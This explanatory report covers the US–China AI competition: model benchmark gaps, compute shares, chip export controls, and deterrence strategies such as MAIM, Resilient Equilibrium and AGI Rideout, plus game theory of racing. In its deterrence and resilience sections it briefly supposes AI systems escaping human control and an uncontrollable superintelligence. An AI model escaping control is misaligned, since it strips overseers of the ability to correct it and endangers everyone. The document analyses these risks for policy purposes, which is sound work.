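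A week after the release, the British and American testers published much less favorable results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models used an average of 20 of the flaws to run code of their choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. Kimi K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. The tests were preliminary and few, and they covered only hacking, but they show that China had not caught up in everything.

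In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Passing one well-known American model is easier than passing the best one, which changes every few weeks.

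Distillation may also make Chinese models look stronger than they are. A model trained on a rival's answers should do well on the kinds of question its developer asked the rival, and perhaps less well on unfamiliar work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, because American companies try to stop their models from giving the most dangerous answers in that field. This explanation fits GLM-5.2 poorly, since that model was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

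Unreleased American models make the true gap larger than the gap between released models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before anyone could buy access. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. A forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compares Kimi K2.6 with the American models on sale and estimates a lag of under two months. But Anthropic reportedly had Mythos running internally by February, and counting it raises the estimate to about six months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, though a company trying to catch up has more reason to release quickly.

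Some government tests can instead overstate the American lead. CAISI ran its hacking tests on versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. Ordinary customers, including criminals, get versions that refuse more requests, so for them the gap between an American model and a Chinese one that anyone can download and modify is smaller than the scores suggest. For an intelligence agency with full access to an American model, the scores are about right.

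### Computing power

In January 2026 Kahl estimated that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%. That roughly sevenfold lead looks quite different from a lead of a few months.

These shares are calculated by firm, so they are a better guide to who controls the chips than to who uses them. A Chinese company that rents a data centre in Malaysia from a foreign owner is using computing power that may count towards somebody else's share. China therefore probably has access to somewhat more than 10% of the computing power, but there is no good public figure for how much more.

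The gap in the computing used to train individual models is wider still. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, nearly 16 times as many. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for his company's models had typically been too high. Even if GPT-5 took only five times as many operations, it would be striking that Moonshot's model came within 5 points of it three months later. Chinese developers make up for much of their lack of hardware by using efficient methods and learning from existing models.

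Hardware still matters because developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and those needs grow when AI does more of the research. If both countries had equally good AI systems for doing research, a country with seven times the computing power could run about seven times as many of them. An American lead in computing power could therefore matter more in a few years than it does for benchmark scores today.

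### The chip controls

The American share is partly the result of policy. The first export controls, in October 2022, set limits on how fast a chip could calculate and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the Biden administration extended the controls to the H800, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20.

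The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide export licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but allowed them again in the summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed, also for a share of the revenue, to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

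Chinese buyers then ordered very few, as Bessent acknowledged in November 2026. Beijing had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and Washington's reversals strengthened Beijing's case for relying on Chinese chips.

Chinese developers had another way to get American chips, which was to rent them abroad. The Commerce Department moved against this in November 2026. In its announcement BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, called the products "super intelligence" chips, by which it meant AI chips in general. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

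- A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for American companies that operate there.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

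The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 rates at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have been more than two and a half times the limit. Networked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across linked sites.

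Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule's effect as significantly more scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. That is fair, since the rule requires licences but does not ban the trade, and its effect depends on how many licences the department grants. The rule is also an odd match for the H200 policy, because Washington is willing to sell China a strong chip but wants to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of them in Johor.

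Chinese factories cannot yet fill the gap, mainly because the Netherlands, under American pressure, has never let them buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made Huawei's AI chips with older machines, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is also scarce. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

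Huawei partly compensates by wiring more chips together, which uses more electricity. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not made working chips with it. The government aimed to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the controls will still have some effect for several years, though less each year.

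### Robots, electricity and adoption

China's lead in robots is about as large as America's in compute. Chinese factories installed 295,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these machines repeat fixed movements and contain little AI, so the figures mainly show that China has the factories, suppliers and engineers to use better robots once they are developed.

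In 2024 China added over 400 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. Much of the Chinese addition was solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum most of the time, so the gap in actual output is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, an American company may have to wait years for a grid connection even if it has plenty of chips, whereas a shortage of chips holds back Chinese companies that have ample power.

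American companies lead in selling access to the most capable models, but many American businesses also use Chinese ones. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. Companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

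The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The risk is real, but it differs from the one that chip controls address. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, so China cannot cut off the supply as Washington can with chips. The larger worries are hidden flaws in the models and a gradual dependence on Chinese developers for new versions. Chinese companies have attracted users despite being several months behind. CAISI had already found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance and security while global use of Chinese models rose rapidly.

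### A steady lag, with a growing gap in capability

Measured in months, the American lead has been fairly steady since 2023 and may have shrunk a little in 2026. The best evidence of convergence is in hacking, where the lead fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, because one institute measured both periods. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but this is weaker evidence because it compares two companies' models and depends on when each company released its model.

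The gap in capability has probably widened. In July 2025 Alibaba's best Qwen3 model was about 2 points behind xAI's Grok 4 on Epoch's index. Three leading Chinese models released between September and December scored almost the same as Qwen3, while American scores rose by several points. In the first part of 2026 open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points. A seven-month lag equalled about 3.5 points at the older, non-reasoning models' pace of improvement, but equals about 8 at the pace since September 2024. People can therefore cite the same data to argue that China is keeping up or that America is pulling away.

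Chip controls lengthen the lag of about half a year, while spillover, the passage of knowledge from the leader to the follower, shortens it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls hold Chinese developers back. It is hard to say how far, because Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls, and so doesn't show the lag before them.

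The effect of spillover is also hard to isolate, but the training figures suggest that it is large. A developer with a small fraction of the computing power probably couldn't stay within months of the frontier if it had to discover everything for itself. If American companies kept their best models private to reduce spillover, Chinese models would catch up with the American models on sale, and the measured lag would shrink even though the real lag might be growing.

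So the balance in models depends on choices that either government, or a few companies, could reverse. If Washington and Beijing both let Chinese companies buy and rent chips freely, the lag would probably fall below four months. If the November rule works and American laboratories become more secretive, the lag could grow to a year or more. The deadline for existing data centres falls in mid-February 2027, so Chinese models released in the second half of that year should be the first real evidence of how much the rented chips mattered.

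## Deterrence and resilience in place of agreed rules

No treaty maintains the current balance in AI between the United States and China, and either government can try to upset it at any time. Strategists have proposed two main ways to keep it stable. A government can threaten to wreck a rival's attempt to pull decisively ahead, or it can make its own country so hard to hurt that a rival's lead matters less. Both ideas draw on nuclear strategy, and both have to work between two countries that can already destroy each other's cities.

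### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the rival could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might neutralize other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, including the rival's allies.

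Promises of good behaviour from Washington would not help much. Once it had a decisive advantage, other countries could no longer put pressure on it, and it is hard to think of anything it could say beforehand that would still bind it. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes this argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate.

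Both dangers are greatest when AI systems do AI research on their own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this "intelligence recursion" from today's research, in which AI assists people. A country that fully automated its AI research might get far ahead of its rivals, but few people would be watching what the systems were designing.

So rivals would disable the project rather than wait, using anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would have less reason to start. Hendrycks and Khoja think states already have the means to do this. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of chips is fragile.

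A standing threat of this kind could obviously start a war, and the proposal includes several measures to prevent that:

- Governments would agree on, or at least signal, a ladder of responses that begins with mild interference and becomes harsher only if the rival carries on.
- They would talk regularly about which AI projects they could not tolerate.
- Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
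- Neither side would fortify its data centres heavily, since the other might take this as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- Inspections and other transparency measures would help each side tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present all this as both prediction and advice. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the two are hard to separate. The difference matters because governments might well sabotage each other's AI, as predicted, without adopting the recommended safeguards, such as an agreed escalation ladder.

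### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI sabotage lacks, or may lack, most of them. Four of these features matter most here.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
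|---|---|---|
| Can the other side see it? | Yes, sensors detect missile launches | Only partly, since much of the work is software |
| Is there a clear threshold? | Yes, the launch itself | No, capability rises step by step |
| Is the threatened response believable? | Yes, a counterattack would almost certainly do terrible damage | Doubtful, since sabotage could fail or lead to war |
| Do the means to respond survive? | Yes, if submarines or mobile launchers are hard to find | Unclear, since a rival that finishes early might block the sabotage |

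Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works by retaliation, MAIM works by preemption, so a state doesn't have to survive an attack before it acts. It also doesn't matter whether the victim can prove who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and add that nuclear deterrence has itself survived considerable strain on its assumptions.

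They are right about the structure, although the originators blurred it when they wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that rival projects aiming for superintelligence "will provoke retaliation". But the Iranian comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

Deterring a rival by threatening preemption is also harder than doing so by threatening retaliation. Nuclear deterrence requires leaders to refrain from an attack that they rarely want to launch and that nobody could mistake for anything else, whereas MAIM requires them to stop short of a more advanced version of the AI development their companies do every day. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither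 side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, while under MAIM both sides plan to strike first.

### Seeing the danger in time

A government has to know how far a project has got to sabotage it in time. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could know this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though American intelligence agencies had been watching Chinese AI for years. A breakthrough could also come quickly, in any of a dozen or more American laboratories or their Chinese counterparts.

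Closer spying would help, but an agent who can tell how near a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal its methods too. Each side therefore has good reason to hide the information the other needs.

Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was racing ahead and order sabotage, when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence. A government that considers the second mistake fatal will lean towards attacking on weak evidence. A rival that knows this has a reason to attack even sooner.

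Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research organization, had raised the same fear soon after the proposal appeared. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* warned that each side would watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, which could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say the race to superintelligence creates that danger with or without MAIM. They argue that governments will spy on each other's laboratories and prepare cyberattacks anyway, and would be better off with an escalation ladder and regular talks. They also think there will be time to react, since most projections have fully automated research taking months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier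 AI, worries that it could take days or weeks. As MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out, MAIM assumes that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and halt development before smarter systems follow.

The reply is only half convincing. Fear of a rival's breakthrough would exist without MAIM, but preparing attacks in advance makes every false alarm more dangerous unless the talks and inspections come with it. Even a laboratory's own staff may find the threshold hard to recognize. Google DeepMind's safety report and a later interview with the company's head gave quite different impressions of how much AI was speeding up its research. A Chinese intelligence officer would have to detect from outside that people were dropping out of that research, when the company did not want to reveal it.

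### Vague thresholds

Wildeford and Delaney think a leader could exploit the lack of a clear threshold by advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. If each training run is only slightly larger than the last, it is never obvious when China should act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research is a usable threshold, and that threats can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no country has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has published what would get one shot down, but the uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful.

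In these examples, though, the deterred act is plainly hostile, and a country usually gains little by moving closer to it in peacetime. AI companies move towards their threshold by doing ordinary, profitable work. A vague warning from Beijing might not reach the people who decide on the next training run, and American officials would have to choose whether to pass it on as an order.

Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a state could use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. That can work only if the rival realizes it has been sabotaged. If a training run fails for no apparent reason, engineers will put it down to bad luck and try again. Anonymous sabotage can therefore delay a project but can't serve as a warning, so attribution matters more to MAIM than its defenders allow.

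### Who would carry out the threat, and who would heed it?

Rehman and colleagues doubted that the threat of attack was credible. Mazarr has since restated their point that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it.

A government might not halt its AI programme even if it believes a rival's threat to sabotage it, because halting would lose it roughly as much as successful sabotage would. If it thinks sabotage has a 70% chance of working, carrying on still leaves a 30% chance of finishing, whereas stopping leaves none. Carrying on therefore looks better unless the attack would do further harm or the rival offers something in return for stopping.

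Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they don't completely stop a determined rival. A rival would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it ignored every warning, it would reveal its intentions, and other states could justify stronger measures. Their better argument is that if a government threatens only fully automated research, its rival can keep most of its AI programme by using slower methods. Complying would then harm the rival much less than being attacked, which greatly weakens the objection.

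The attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but attitudes would have to change in both Washington and Beijing before the crisis began.

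Delaney tries to put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
3. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

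Multiplying the three gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will actually restrain AI development. These are one researcher's judgments, but they also imply a chance of about 17%, roughly two-thirds as high, that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. That dangerous confrontation need not mean war, since the Americans might just move their work to better-protected sites, but it is the situation in which war seems most likely.

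### Would nuclear weapons be enough?

The case for sabotage is much stronger if superintelligence could cancel nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it could not. To escape retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

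A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. Fearon doubts that even a very intelligent machine could work out the odds of success, because the information needed doesn't exist. The defender could also respond in many ways, such as using decoys, moving forces at random, isolating command systems more strictly and delivering bombs without missiles.

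Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads but can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its nuclear programme. If the same is true of China, an AI-driven economic boom would not let the United States dictate terms.

Deterrence would not settle every dispute. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. A country behind in AI could therefore probably protect its survival, but might lose territory or influence that mattered less to it. Taiwan is a hard case because both governments care about it intensely.

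*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that nuclear retaliation has been secure mainly because defeating it costs too much. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defence then has to outspend the attacker ten to one. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging country still paid full price for missiles, that ratio would reverse. The country leading in AI could then afford vast satellite networks to track submarines and launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware cheap enough for this by the mid-2030s.

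The example is weaker than it seems because it needs the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to the missile's. Even a tenfold fall is ambitious. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, production makes up 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI made research and administration free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects components and production engineering to become cheaper too, but companies would still have to pay to build and launch the hardware.

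Deploying satellites and interceptors in such numbers would also take years and be easy to observe, so China would get much clearer warning than it would from a training run. Pimpale argues that China could respond in three ways: build more weapons, act against the American lead in AI while there is still time, or seek a treaty that the United States, as the leader, would have little reason to sign. Fearon accepts that rebuilding a secure deterrent could be expensive and dangerous.

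So nuclear deterrence would probably survive a large gap in AI, though governments might be more nervous. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI, but companies looking for investors are unlikely to follow that advice.

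### Resilient Equilibrium

In February 2026 Mazarr proposed an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium, which rests on a different forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than many advocates think. Progress will be uneven, because some subjects, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex and too subject to chance for raw intelligence to master quickly. Scientists will still have to test discoveries, and factories will still have to make products. Developers will probably also need several new technical approaches, which makes a single leap less likely.

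On this forecast, no single country can ever impose its will on everyone else, so no moment is worth starting a war over. The dangers build up gradually instead. Terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen, criminals might attack power and water systems, and AI systems might escape control. The United States and China can't solve any of these problems by destroying each other's data centres.

Mazarr's strategy has four elements:

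- **Restraint and reassurance:** The two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They could also cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and the United States would avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence:** The United States would learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to tell who was behind an attack.
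- **Continued investment:** It would keep developing and applying AI so as not to fall decisively behind, since a country that fears defeat may do something desperate.
- **Resilience:** It would disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure, greatly improve cybersecurity, and prepare essential services to keep running when systems fail. This is the centre of the strategy, and it also includes work on keeping AI under control.

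Resilience also serves to deter attacks. If a country can absorb an attack and still retaliate by various means, a rival can't expect the attack to go unpunished. Mazarr regards this ability as the AI equivalent of the nuclear forces that kept the peace in the Cold War.

The evidence so far mostly favours Mazarr's forecast, because Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones and people still steer most of the research at Google DeepMind. Mazarr also expected the first serious AI-enabled threats within months, and the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 roughly fits. But supporters of MAIM worry about what happens after research becomes fully automated, and gradual progress before that point is weak evidence of how progress will go afterwards. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change everything, and that governments might act on a mistaken belief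 in one.

The strategy includes safeguards for that case, but its parts are not fully consistent. Mazarr wants Washington to see as much as possible of China's AI while concealing and dispersing its own. If Beijing did the same, each government would know less about the other, and the false alarms Arnold describes would become more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily fortified race would invite panic. Mueller describes the underlying choice a country faces between making itself as safe as possible from attack and reassuring its rival by staying vulnerable. If both countries invest to avoid falling behind, the race continues, even though the aim is modest for either one alone.

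### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply this idea to the whole transition to AGI. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

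Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has two main tasks. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would do less damage and tempt a rival less. It would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which may change quickly, so that a sudden improvement does not encourage aggression. While Mazarr's strategy relies partly on gradual progress, Frelinger and Mueller try to prepare for whatever happens, which is sensible when forecasts differ by decades.

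Mueller's earlier chapter explains why protection is appealing. A threat works only if the rival believes it, whereas a backup data centre is already there when the rival considers attacking. But the defender has to pay in advance, and an AI industry has many weak points, from power lines to the people who work in it. Guarding most of them may achieve little if the attacker can strike one that is unguarded. The American industry's size and variety help, since no small attack could cripple it. However, private companies own most of it, and they may resist duplicating equipment or tightening security if that slows them down.

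Resilience could also benefit a country that is never attacked. A July 2026 RAND analysis argues that even modest advantages in managing risk could let a country that develops advanced AI after its rival pull ahead later. Those advantages would matter most if AI failures spread through infrastructure, supply chains or labour markets. A country that could keep functioning during such failures would gain on one that had better models but suffered repeated disruption.

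The military half of the strategy is harder to judge. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers would have to cross open ground under much better surveillance. If so, a country should be able to counter a rival's new forces for less than the rival spent building them. But many weapons that can stop an invasion can also support one, so Chinese planners might not accept that American preparations were defensive.

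Resilience also offers more protection against a rival's success than against a loss of control. If a developer on either side released a superintelligence that nobody could control, spare data centres would help little. Under MAIM, states at least direct their threats at the research most likely to produce such a system, while Frelinger and Mueller do not propose slowing that research.

### How much agreement each approach needs

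MAIM relies on threats, but it also needs a good deal of agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms require no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. Nearly everything that distinguishes the scheme from plain sabotage requires the other side's cooperation. One government can announce a threshold, but both must agree on what it means, allow inspections and leave data centres exposed.

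MAIM also requires the saboteur to slow its own AI development. Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China attacked American AI while racing ahead with its own, and would be more willing to negotiate if China slowed down too. A working version of MAIM would therefore amount to a shared limit on AI development, enforced by threats rather than by a court or inspectorate. Delaney thinks the limit would last only with verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to exceed it in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja seem comfortable with this. They describe deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements and hope it will hold for some years until something more stable replaces it.

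Resilient Equilibrium needs an explicit pledge from both governments to limit attacks, but not AI development. The pledge is therefore an agreement but not regulation in the sense used here. The United States could make the first pledge alone, as a formal doctrine. Neither side could easily check that the other was keeping its pledge, because the easiest kinds of sabotage are also the hardest to trace. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for pledges to solve the problem and treats them as a base for further steps. Even if the pledges failed, the intelligence and resilience would still be worth having.

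Of the three, AGI Rideout depends least on agreement with China, so it comes closest to a balance without rules. Mueller has recommended talks with China on shared risks, but backup systems and better defences work whether or not Beijing agrees to anything. Washington could start on them at once, and would first have to persuade the American companies that own the data centres.

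## What game theory says about racing

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Researchers have used it to ask whether the United States and China would race to build superintelligence even if both governments thought it might end in disaster. Some conclude that two self-interested states would race however bad the disaster. Others think the two could hold back without anyone forcing them to. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the rival would behave, how much winning is worth and how much harm a catastrophe would do.

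### A two-player example

The following illustrative example is simpler than the published models. Two equally capable states each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause until they can build it safely.

- Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.
- If both race or both pause, each wins half the time.
- If only one races, it always wins.
- Any race carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that costs both states C, and then nobody gets the prize.

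If both states pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15C. The two payoffs are equal when C is about 2.33, so if its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when C is above that figure. Since losing is worth 0, the difference between losing and catastrophe must then be more than about 2.33 times the difference between winning and losing.

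| What happens | Payoff to a state if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

If the rival races in this example, a state that pauses loses the race and still faces the same 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing is then better by about 0.43 whatever C is, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Once C passes 2.33, mutual pausing is also an equilibrium.

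Which of the two happens depends on trust. With C at 4, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause. With C at 10, 27% is enough. The worse the catastrophe, the less trust a state needs in order to pause, but it always needs some.

An equilibrium is stable only in the sense that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Two states racing towards a 15% chance of catastrophe can be in equilibrium, so a balance could last for years without agreed rules and still be a very bad one.

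### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

With C at 1, the example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both paused. With C at 4, it is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each state wants to pause if the other will. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if a state gains more by racing while its rival pauses than it would if both paused, and a trust dilemma if it gains less.

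In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worthless unless breaking it brings a penalty, but in a trust dilemma each state wants to keep its promise as long as it believes the other will, so good information might be enough. The trust dilemma is probably the best theoretical argument that restraint could hold without binding limits, but it applies only if both governments are frightened enough and can see enough of each other's work.

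Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general condition. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of being first, where x is less than a half. Any acceleration costs both countries c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

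(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating alone, which equals the extra chance of being first multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. If accelerating raises a country's chance from 50% to 80%, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma unless c exceeds 30% of the difference between A and B. If it does, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

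Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real race is a trust dilemma. They start by accepting what advocates of racing believe, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. They then argue that these beliefs make racing extremely dangerous:

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
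- If an AI can defeat any army, losing control of it threatens the state that built it. A decisive advantage also requires a very rapid leap in capability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the result.
- The few people in charge of the AI could seize power at home, so an American victory might end American democracy.

In one illustrative set of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, neither state would want to race unless it expected the other to.

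The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that states care mainly about survival. Under that assumption, winning adds nothing that would justify even a small risk, because both countries survive if both hold back. But a government that wants to dominate its rival or get very rich would be tempted to race. The White House's 2025 strategy refers to "global dominance", which fits the assumption badly. A decisive advantage also makes winning more valuable, although it makes losing control more dangerous.

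Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that cares only about survival could still decide to race. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it should build, because that is the smaller risk. If inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10%, Washington should stop. Much of the argument is therefore about how likely the other side is to cheat.

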